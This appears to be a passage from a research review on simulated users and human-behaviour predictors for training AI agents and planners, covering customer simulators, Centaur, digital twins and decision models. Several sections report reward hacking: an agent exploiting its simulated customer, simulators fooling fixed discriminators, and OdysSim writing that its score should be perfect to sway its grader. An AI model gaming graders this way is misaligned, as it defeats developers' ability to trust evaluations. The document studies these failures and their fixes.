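Zeng and colleagues trained two agents from the same foundation model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Another foundation model, DeepSeek-V3.2, simulated the customer for both, at temperature 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The agent trained with the more predictable customer, at temperature 0.1, learned faster and earned more reward.

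They then tested both agents on a public set of customer-service tasks. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, the agent trained at temperature 0.1 kept its high score throughout training. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the same agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the other agent.

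A predictable customer is easier to serve, so the higher training reward is not by itself evidence of exploitation. The later fall is stronger evidence, because the extra training made the agent worse with one simulated customer but not with another. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. It might also have lost the ability to handle wording it no longer met in training, which would be distribution shift rather than exploitation.

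These tests used GPT-4.1 as an unfamiliar customer and involved no humans. An agent that does well with both models could still fail with people if the models share faults. Raising the temperature is also a limited remedy. It makes a simulator's less likely answers more common, but a model that almost never loses patience at temperature 1.0 will give an agent almost no practice with impatient customers.

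### What people thought of the trained assistants

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with people in the study described in the first section. The assistants had the same graders, grading instructions and training algorithm, and all started from the same foundation model, which has 3 billion parameters and is small by current standards.

Each participant chose something to write, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

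The assistant trained on role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (54.3% to 61.8%). It also won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the assistant trained on role-play. Participants often described its writing as more personal and natural, though some found it too long.

The human study included only the simplest of three role-playing simulators. The second started each conversation with a real person's opening message, and the third gave the simulated user a trait such as impatience. Suh and colleagues compared assistants trained on all three using WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 real conversations. Each assistant wrote the next reply in a conversation, and language models checked the reply against a list of requirements.

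| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|
| Role-playing, 14 billion parameters | 55.4% |
| Role-playing with real opening messages, 14 billion | 59.9% |
| Role-playing with traits, 14 billion | 61.3% |
| Role-playing with traits, newer model, 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages, 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages, 14 billion | 68.4% |
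| Fine-tuned on human messages, 32 billion | 75.0% |

More realistic role-play helped, but even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than the largest role-playing simulator did. Making the fine-tuned simulator larger also helped. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version won 56.8% of direct comparisons against the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version. Larger fine-tuned simulators were also better at predicting what real users wrote.

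Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from larger role-playing simulators. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a user. A small gain is still possible. When two role-playing simulators came from the same newer model family, the assistant trained with the larger one won 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulators, because its conversations come from WildChat, the same public collection as the messages they were trained on. The human study has no such link, so it is stronger evidence, but it covered only writing, where a realistic simulator may matter most. In creative writing on WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained on simple role-play. The two did not clearly differ in mathematics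 or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

### Changing the simulator as an early warning

Suh and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar simulators suggest how a developer could look for this kind of failure before involving people. The table shows average grades out of 100 for three of the assistants.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
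|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other human messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good unless a fine-tuned simulator plays the user, in which case their scores differ by almost 10 points. Neither assistant had trained with the simulator in the last row, which learned from conversations in a different period and with different chatbots. One assistant's familiarity with the simulator therefore does not fully explain the gap in that row, although the two fine-tuned simulators probably resemble each other.

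The test correctly identified the better assistant but overestimated the other. Training with simple role-play raised the grade by about 12 points with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people had no detectable preference for the trained assistant over the untrained one. This may be because the same language models graded both the training conversations and the tests. An assistant that has learned to get high grades from those models will keep getting them whichever simulator plays the user. Testing with a new simulator can therefore give a useful warning, but a good result cannot replace a test with people.

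Short tests may also miss the problem. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained on role-play with real opening messages. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both assistants' grades fell as the conversation went on, but the role-play-trained assistant's grades fell faster. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the gap between the two assistants stayed about the same.

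Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much such errors can add up. Let J(people) and J(simulator) be an assistant's expected total reward with each kind of user, H the number of turns, and R the largest possible reward for a turn. Let δᵢ measure how much the simulator's answers differ from people's at turn *i*. Then

|J(people) − J(simulator)| ≤ R × Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ

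with *i* running from 0 to H − 1. An error at turn *i* counts H − i times because it can affect the reward for that turn and every later one. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is δ × H(H + 1)/2, which is 15δ for a five-turn conversation and 55δ for a ten-turn one.

This is an upper limit, so the actual gap may be much smaller. It assumes a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns. The formula applies to a fixed assistant, but training changes the assistant and therefore its conversations. If training leads it towards situations where the simulator is less accurate, δ increases. Suh and colleagues caution that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes.

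### Simulated customers who make the job easy

Zhou and colleagues measured how simulated users differ from people. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. All 31 were foundation models, including four fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour. The agent serving the customers was always GPT-5.2.

They combined their measurements into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare how simulated and real customers behave:

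- **Communication (D1):** how long, varied and polite their messages are.
- **Information (D2):** how much detail they give, and how early.
- **Clarification (D3):** how often they ask questions or express doubt.
- **Reaction (D4):** how often they show frustration, blame the agent or change their approach.

Each part averages several measures. If a behaviour has rate *x* among simulated customers and rate *y* among people, its score is

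100 × 2 × min(x, y) / (x + y)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 = 47.6.

The fifth part concerns the agent's success. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap at each level between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The sixth part uses a survey taken after each conversation. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average difference between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole index is

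(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)) / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six scores, while groups of people compared with one another averaged 92.7. The largest gap was in communication, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better simulators: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

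Most of the simulated customers were too cooperative. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human customer gave a name and postcode with no other words, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in polite full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method together, and finished in three turns.

This cooperation makes agents look better than they are. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A developer relying on the most favourable simulator would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations, but people would experience about 36.

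Zhou and colleagues did not train an agent with these simulators, but the same fault would weaken training. If the simulated customer volunteers every detail, an agent that asks good questions gets no more reward than one that asks none. Asking the simulator to rate the agent would not solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the rating scale.

A more difficult simulated customer is not always more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with the four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. One simulator sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. An agent trained with such a simulator would learn to cope with mistakes that customers do not make.

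The index could fail to detect a simulator that makes people too alike. It compares average rates, so a simulator in which every customer is polite 15.3% of the time would score perfectly on politeness, even if some real customers are always polite and others never are. It also counts words that suggest frustration anywhere in a conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The human participants, all in the United States, were acting out a role, and someone who has really lost a booking may behave differently.

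Prompting alone did not fix the problem in a small test of 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

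### Training simulators to behave more like people

Several methods published in 2026 train the simulator to be more realistic. The strongest evidence for such a method would come from training an assistant with the simulator and then testing the assistant with people. Of the methods discussed here, only Suh and colleagues' fine-tuning on human messages has been tested this way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for being hard to tell from a particular person. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a language model a person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. The model gives a score *s* from 1 to 7, where a high score means that it thinks the person wrote the simulated one. The simulator's reward is

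(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 removes any incentive for the simulator to seem more human than the real person. In early experiments without the cap, the simulator learned to exploit the judge this way.

In a test, 360 people took the simulated message for the real one 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% in Reddit discussions. With fine-tuning alone, the rates were 49% and 41%. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so in chatbot conversations people found the simulator slightly more convincing than the real users.

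This test assessed messages one at a time, but a simulator used for training has to meet a stricter standard. A simulator that always writes the most typical human reply could pass the test without exposing an assistant to unusual users. Wang and colleagues leave the question of whether Turing-RL produces better assistants to future work.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of fine-tuned simulators, which often sound natural but stray from the request they are supposed to make. Its simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts as an 8-billion-parameter foundation model fine-tuned on users' messages to chatbots. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for covering the whole request, ending the conversation at the right time, and passing as human to a *discriminator*, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated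 ones.

The simulator learned to fool a fixed discriminator within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. In the final evaluation, 71.8% of the simulator's conversations passed as natural, compared with 11.3% when the discriminator stayed fixed. With no reward for naturalness, 42.0% passed, so a reward that the simulator can exploit may be worse than none.

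Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it passed basic quality checks, covered at least 80% of the request, ended properly, and at least one of three detectors classed it as natural. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. The gain came mainly from staying on task. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% for the version before reinforcement learning. Language models and trained detectors did all the scoring. Gul and colleagues do not report training an assistant with the simulator.

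*OdysSim* trains one 8-billion-parameter foundation model more broadly, on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, including conversations, role-play and psychology experiments, and then uses reinforcement learning on 23 kinds of task. The model had no training on customer-service conversations that involve software tools, but it scored 93.2 for reaction on Zhou and colleagues' test, almost equal to the human score of 93.5. Its overall index was slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1's.

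The simulator itself learned to exploit its reward during training. In one social task, it wrote in the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect, which influenced the language model grading it. A detector and a penalty reduced this from 20–25% of conversations to almost none. In another task, the grader subtracted points for each error, and the simulator learned to give replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little to get wrong. The researchers changed the scoring and rewarded replies of a realistic length. As with UserLM-2.0, the published tests concern the simulator, not an assistant trained with it.

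Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained assistants using a method they call Calibrated Interactive RL. A 4-billion-parameter foundation model learned to edit documents and solve mathematics problems with a simulated user. Training with an ordinary prompted simulator raised its mathematics accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, but lowered its editing score, which measures overlap with the correct text, from 32.2 to 26.1. Training with a fine-tuned simulator raised both scores, to 91.5% and 34.6.

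The paper describes a simulator that learns from human conversations, but in the experiments it learned from conversations in which a larger language model played the user. The results therefore show that imitating a larger model's simulated users can improve training, but they don't show that learning from human conversations would. No people took part in testing the assistants either.

Realism scores may also be a poor guide to which simulator will train the best assistant. Suh and colleagues' simulator produced few valid conversations by Gul and colleagues' standard, yet people preferred the assistant trained with it. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator fine-tuned on the same kind of data, scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, while an ordinary prompted GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. The tasks differ, since a customer-service simulator has to follow detailed instructions and a writing assistant's user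 can be vague. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical assistants with high- and low-scoring simulators and repeat the human study to find out whether either score predicts how well an assistant performs with people.

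## Centaur and digital twins: how well general models of people handle new situations and individual differences

Each predictor of human behaviour described so far was built or prompted for one kind of task, such as driving, bargaining or customer service. A planner that deals with people in many settings would need a predictor that still works in situations nobody has recorded and that captures how individuals differ.

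### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is a foundation model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains text transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In some experiments, people repeatedly pick one of two slot machines, and the transcript records each pick and its reward. Centaur was trained to predict only the words that recorded people's choices, so the training was behaviour cloning across many tasks.

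Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
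| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of 64% (e^−0.44) to the choice the person made. The specialised models' score of 0.56 corresponds to 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments.

Centaur's success with new people suggests that the predictor can be used with strangers, provided the task is familiar. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same underlying choices, so it mainly tested new wording. Psych-101 contained experiments with two slot machines and others with more than three, so the three-machine test fell between cases Centaur had seen. The reasoning test is closer to a planner's situation, because an untried action may lie well outside the training cases. Centaur improved on Llama in that test too, but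 the probability it gave the right choice was typically only about 19%.

Experiments also have an advantage over traffic recordings. The experimenter usually decides what each participant sees, so the data show how people respond to an intervention, which is closer to what a planner needs to predict. This advantage applies only to the kinds of situation that experimenters have set up.

Centaur also reproduced differences between people in one well-known task. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one place but occasionally to another, and a second choice there may earn a reward. Some people repeat a first choice that was followed by a reward. Others work out which first choice is most likely to lead back to the rewarding place, and many mix the two strategies. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it also used both strategies and mixtures of them, much as people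 did. Psych-101 included this task, however, so the result does not show that Centaur would reproduce the mix of strategies in an unfamiliar task.

### Predicting the next choice and predicting a sequence

A planner that looks several steps ahead has to feed the predictor's guesses back into it, as the bargaining software did when it simulated the rest of a conversation. A predictor can be good at predicting the next choice but bad at simulating a whole sequence. Suppose a person picks option A 55 times and then option B 45 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly. But if the rule were given only the first choice and then its own predictions, it would predict A forever.

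*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness in Centaur. In one task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. People usually change their choice several trials after such a swap. Centaur predicted single choices better than Llama did, but when it generated its own sequence it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama's sequences looked more natural. The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning model rather than people, so the evidence against Centaur here is its failure to switch.

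In another task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have many choices left in which to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur's behaviour the way it affects people's. The two teams used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

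The danger for a planner is that a simulated person keeps behaving the same way when a real person would change their behaviour. For example, a shop considering a series of price rises might see simulated customers accept each rise because they had accepted the one before.

### Whether the predictor uses the situation

Many critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that successful prediction is not successful explanation, and that the model has none of the basic limits of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that Centaur could be trained to predict that people remember long lists better than short ones, which no serious theory of memory allows. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), by the same group, argues that Centaur performs only one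 task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, rather than 160.

Explanations matter to a planner because a theory with a mechanism rules out some behaviour even where there are no data. Centaur has no comparable constraint to keep its predictions human-like when a planner tries something new. Bowers and colleagues report that it behaved in wildly implausible ways when they made simple changes to an experiment or gave it absurd instructions.

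Another criticism, more directly relevant to planning, comes from *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). Researchers replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order always to answer "J". Centaur should then have predicted "J" every time. It still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models did, apparently by picking up patterns in the rest of the transcript, though less well than with the correct instructions.

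A predictor like this receives a planner's possible action as text. If it ignored that text and only extrapolated from the person's earlier choices, it would predict the same response to every action, like the driving models that ignore the car's own plan.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested how far this happens. They fine-tuned smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments. If a person has k options, guessing scores ln k, so they measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

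R = (ln k − score with information removed) / (ln k − original score)

Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage. When Oh and Gobet replaced what participants saw and earned with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", this figure fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing. When only participants' earlier choices were left, it was −26%.

On average, these models' predictions did depend on what participants saw, which is reassuring for a planner that changes what a person sees. The small effect of removing instructions is less reassuring. The rest of the transcript may often make the rules obvious, but a planner that changed only a rule stated at the start, such as a refund policy, might find that the forecast hardly changed. The test did not include Centaur.

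### Experiments outside the training set

Psych-201 is a larger collection, with 208,021 people and about 25.9 million responses. Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 of its experiments that the models had not trained on. Eight of the models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had scored almost the same on Psych-101, between 0.509 and 0.537. On the new experiments their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

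Scores from the two collections are not directly comparable, because some experiments offer more options or are harder to predict. The important result is that the gap between models is wider on unfamiliar experiments. A developer who tested only on familiar ones would see little reason to pay for a larger predictor, and would discover the difference only when the planner faced unfamiliar situations.

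Fine-tuning also helped less on the new experiments, where only three of Oh and Gobet's fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model, compared with all fourteen on Psych-101. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that Centaur improved on its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in new tasks. The findings are compatible, because a small fine-tuned model can improve on its starting point and still lose to a larger untuned one.

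The same 2026 study found that training a language model to be a useful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. The drop after instruction training grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This fits the finding that simulated customers built on such assistants are too cooperative.

Planning is probably a harder test of Centaur than even the new experiments were, because psychologists designed those experiments without looking for its mistakes, whereas a planner's search tends to find them. Centaur's predictions about an action no experiment covered can still suggest what to try. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that developed theories of choice from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then compared the theories with ten experiments on people and report that such theories can carry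 over to people.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model given one person's earlier answers and told to respond as that person would. Researchers hope that enough detail about the person will correct the model's tendency to make simulated people too similar.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised November 2026) built digital twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and views, then completed surveys and played economic games for money. The foundation model Claude Opus 5.5 answered General Social Survey questions on each person's behalf, without having seen that person's own answers.

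| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer on another occasion, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Using demographic details was hardly better than predicting the same answer for everyone, while the interview helped a good deal. The interview did not help with the economic games, where the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone. Most planners need to predict behaviour that is closer to choices with money at stake than to stated opinions.

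In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) obtained much weaker results over a wider range of questions. They recruited from an existing set of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. In all, 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new sub-studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same sub-study questions.

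For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It averaged 0.197, which means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Twins given only demographic details reached 0.145. The full twins came closer on accuracy, measured as

1 − (average distance between person and twin) / (width of the answer scale)

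The digital twins' accuracy of 0.748 is much less impressive than it sounds. Random answers scored 0.629, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and twins with only demographic details scored 0.746.

Digital twins can rank two people correctly and still get both of their answers wrong. Suppose two people rate their interest in an offer at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins predict 3 and 5. A planner can use these forecasts to decide whom to contact first, but may be misled about whether either person is interested enough to buy.

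The twins' answers also varied less than people's, with a smaller standard deviation in 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is the first of five distortions that Peng and colleagues describe. The last column of the table suggests how each could affect a planner.

| Distortion | Evidence | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to people's | The planner makes everyone much the same offer |
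| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer still to those of twins with only demographic details | It treats people of the same age and income alike |
| Uneven accuracy | Twins matched educated, wealthier and politically moderate people best | It makes more mistakes about everyone else |
| Ideological bias | Twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive | It overestimates how willingly people accept automated decisions |
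| Excess rationality | Twins showed perfect knowledge on factual questions and missed some common errors of judgement | It expects customers to notice a fee that many overlook |

Well-known experiments can hide the last problem. The twins showed a strong tendency to accept a default option in a classic experiment, which was probably described in the language model's training data, but not in a new one. A developer who checked a predictor only against famous findings would overestimate how closely it matches human behaviour.

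Changing the language model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best setup reached a correlation of 0.232. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1 as a basis for digital twins, possibly because the questions were formatted differently from its training data.

The limited information about each person is part of the difficulty. Peng and colleagues also trained an ordinary statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well without any answers to that question as the model did with answers from about 180 people. They are therefore useful when a planner has no data on a question, but they don't closely match any individual. Richer information can help more with some questions. In Park and colleagues' study, the correlation for personality traits was 0.86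 for twins given the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.73 for those given only demographic details.

### What missing variation costs

Suppose a shop's software decides how much attention to give each customer, from 0 for none to 10 for constant help. Half of the customers want 0 and half want 10. The predictor estimates 5 for everyone, so the planner gives everyone 5, which is 5 points away from what each customer wants.

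The predictor's average matches the true average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so checking it would not reveal the error in the spread. The standard deviation of what customers want is 5, but the predicted standard deviation is 0.

How much harm this does depends on how people react to a poor match. Suppose a sale is worth 10 points, a customer buys only if the level of attention is within 2 of what they want, and asking the customer first subtracts 1 point.

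| Plan | Predicted score | True average score |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Give everyone 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask, then give what the customer wants | 9 | 9 |

The planner picks the worst of these plans. It also has no reason to ask a question, as a shop assistant would, because the predictor's output leaves no uncertainty about the answer. A homogenised model likewise removes a car's reason to edge forward at a junction to see how other drivers respond.

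If the loss were the distance between what people want and what they get, knowing that there are two groups would not be enough to reduce it. Giving everyone 0 would be off by 10 for half of the customers and exactly right for the rest, so the average loss would still be 5. To do better, the planner would also have to find out which group each customer belonged to, or let customers choose.

Real predictors rarely remove all variation, so the loss is usually smaller than in this example. The digital twins in the Columbia-led study by Peng and colleagues still varied, though less than people did.

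### Decision models

A *decision model* is a newer kind of foundation model that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten of them with eight language models. Its main results are for the four decision models that score highest on a general benchmark.

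In a household survey, people said how they would change their spending if their earnings rose or fell by 10%. Saxena and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the spread of each model's answers was from the spread of people's answers, with 0 being a perfect match. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.66. All but two of the language models did worse, scoring between 1.22 and 2.47, because they concentrated on too few answers. The four leading decision models scored better than every language model, and predicted the typical answer about as well as the language models did.

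Results were more mixed in economic games. The leading decision models again matched the spread of human choices better, in 79 of 80 comparisons, but language models were better at giving a typical choice. A planner that needs one best guess might prefer a language model, but the spread matters more if it has to weigh several possible reactions.

The effect of this difference was clearest in data from a real job application. Applicants chose between a standard office job and one with different working arrangements, at various wages. The share choosing each job shifted gradually with the wage gap. The decision models reproduced this, whereas the language models tended to switch from one job to the other all at once. An employer relying on a language model might conclude that a small pay rise would win over every applicant.

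These tests compared groups, so they do not show that a decision model can predict which applicant would accept which job. The models' training data also probably included some of the human data. Between 25% and 30% of the real applicants seemed to choose without paying attention, behaviour the models hardly reproduced. Because a decision model needs a list of options, it cannot predict a reaction that is not on the list.

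The leading decision models were also roughly ten times as fast as the fastest language model. A planner could use the time saved to compare many more actions, though that would worsen the optimiser's curse.

### When many systems make the same mistake

A homogenised model causes trouble even if only one system uses it. Sharing a predictor is a separate problem, because even one that represents the variety of human behaviour well can lead many systems into the same mistake, as happened with the two Waymo cars and the towed pickup.

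Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 5% chance of misjudging a certain kind of driver.

| | Cars err independently | Cars err together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 50 | 50 |
| What usually happens | Between 36 and 64 errors | No errors |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | Practically zero | 5% |

The average is the same in both cases. The expected harm is also the same if each error does the same small amount of harm regardless of other errors. The difference matters when errors make one another worse. For example, 50 stopped cars cause local delays, but 1,000 stopped at once could block a city's roads.

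The errors need not be identical for this to matter. If *n* systems each have an error probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance in the number of errors is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

With no correlation, the standard deviation for the 1,000 cars is about 7. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 69.

Most research on this problem concerns hiring and similar decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a sudden shock. Separate rankings can produce better hires even if each is less accurate, because one firm may hire a good applicant the other missed. In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, and the second firm chooses after the first. A shared algorithm ranks the best applicant first 80% of the time and last otherwise, so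 one of the firms hires that person 80% of the time. If the firms instead rank applicants independently, and each puts the best applicant first only 60% of the time and last otherwise, the second firm still has a 60% chance of hiring that person when the first doesn't. One of them therefore hires the best applicant 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84% of the time.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines the risk that some people may be rejected everywhere they apply. If two independent systems each wrongly reject 5% of applicants, both will wrongly reject 0.25% of applicants. If the systems make all the same errors, both will wrongly reject 5%, which is 20 times as many. The paper proposes that systems with shared components, such as training data or a foundation model, will more often treat the same person the same way, but its results for foundation models were mixed.

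Using models from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two unrelated models that both get it wrong would agree a third of the time. The paper reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. As predictors improve, their remaining mistakes could therefore overlap more.

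These results do not transfer directly to planning around people. The hiring models concern firms competing for the same applicants, and even then, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it analyses. The study of correlated errors used questions with a correct answer, while people in the same situation may reasonably do different things. The closest evidence on predicting people is that simulated listeners agreed with one another more than with the people they were meant to represent.

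### Simulated populations as a business

Several companies sell simulated populations to help clients make decisions. Usually a manager does the planning, comparing products, prices or messages by how the simulated people react.

Simile, which grew out of the research by Park and colleagues, builds agents based on real people. In *The Simulation Company*, Simile says it is also developing a foundation model to predict human behaviour in any situation. One client is CVS Health, an American pharmacy and healthcare company. Simile says the agents for CVS Health draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people. CVS Health says it uses them to explore customer journeys, market responses and operational trade-offs.

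According to Aaru's *How a simulation works*, a simulation starts with the client's decision. The client states the options, what would count as success, and which groups of people could affect the result. The example is a grocery chain deciding how hard to promote its own brand. Fortune (2026) reports that Aaru trains and tests its system on what people do, such as how they vote and what they buy, rather than what they say.

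Both companies point to evidence of accuracy. Simile's head of product told The Star that its responses are between 85% and 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population (*To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, 2026). That range means little without a baseline. In the table of survey results above, the best twins matched 72.8% of answers, which is 92% of the rate at which people matched their own answers. By the same calculation, predicting the most common answer for everyone would be 75% accurate.

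Gallup, the polling company and a partner of Simile, compared simulated answers with those of its own survey panel. In early results, the simulated spread of answers for the general population was close enough to the panel's to justify further work, particularly on topics covered in the original interviews. It is still unclear how well the simulation does on topics further from those interviews.

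In its best-documented test, Aaru simulated the accounting and consulting firm EY's survey of 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets. Aaru says it never saw the survey's results and finished the simulation in a day, while the survey had taken six months. EY, which is Aaru's partner, reports a median correlation of 90% between the simulated and actual results.

A blind test is much better evidence than a comparison with results that may have been in the model's training data. But even in a blind test, predictions can correlate highly with the real results while varying much less. Suppose 10%, 50% and 90% of investors agree with three statements, and a simulation predicts 45%, 50% and 55%. The correlation is perfect, but two of the predictions are wrong by 35 percentage points.

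Simulating more people does not correct such errors. With a million simulated answers, we would know the simulation's own average almost exactly, but not how far it is from the real average. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the average answer from all the twins was about as close to the truth as the average from ten real people.

Rerunning a survey also tests the simulation on questions chosen in advance. Clients instead use it to pick the product or message that simulated customers like best, so the optimiser's curse applies. A stronger test would compare the predicted and actual results of the options that clients chose.

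## Detecting wrong predictions of people before and during use

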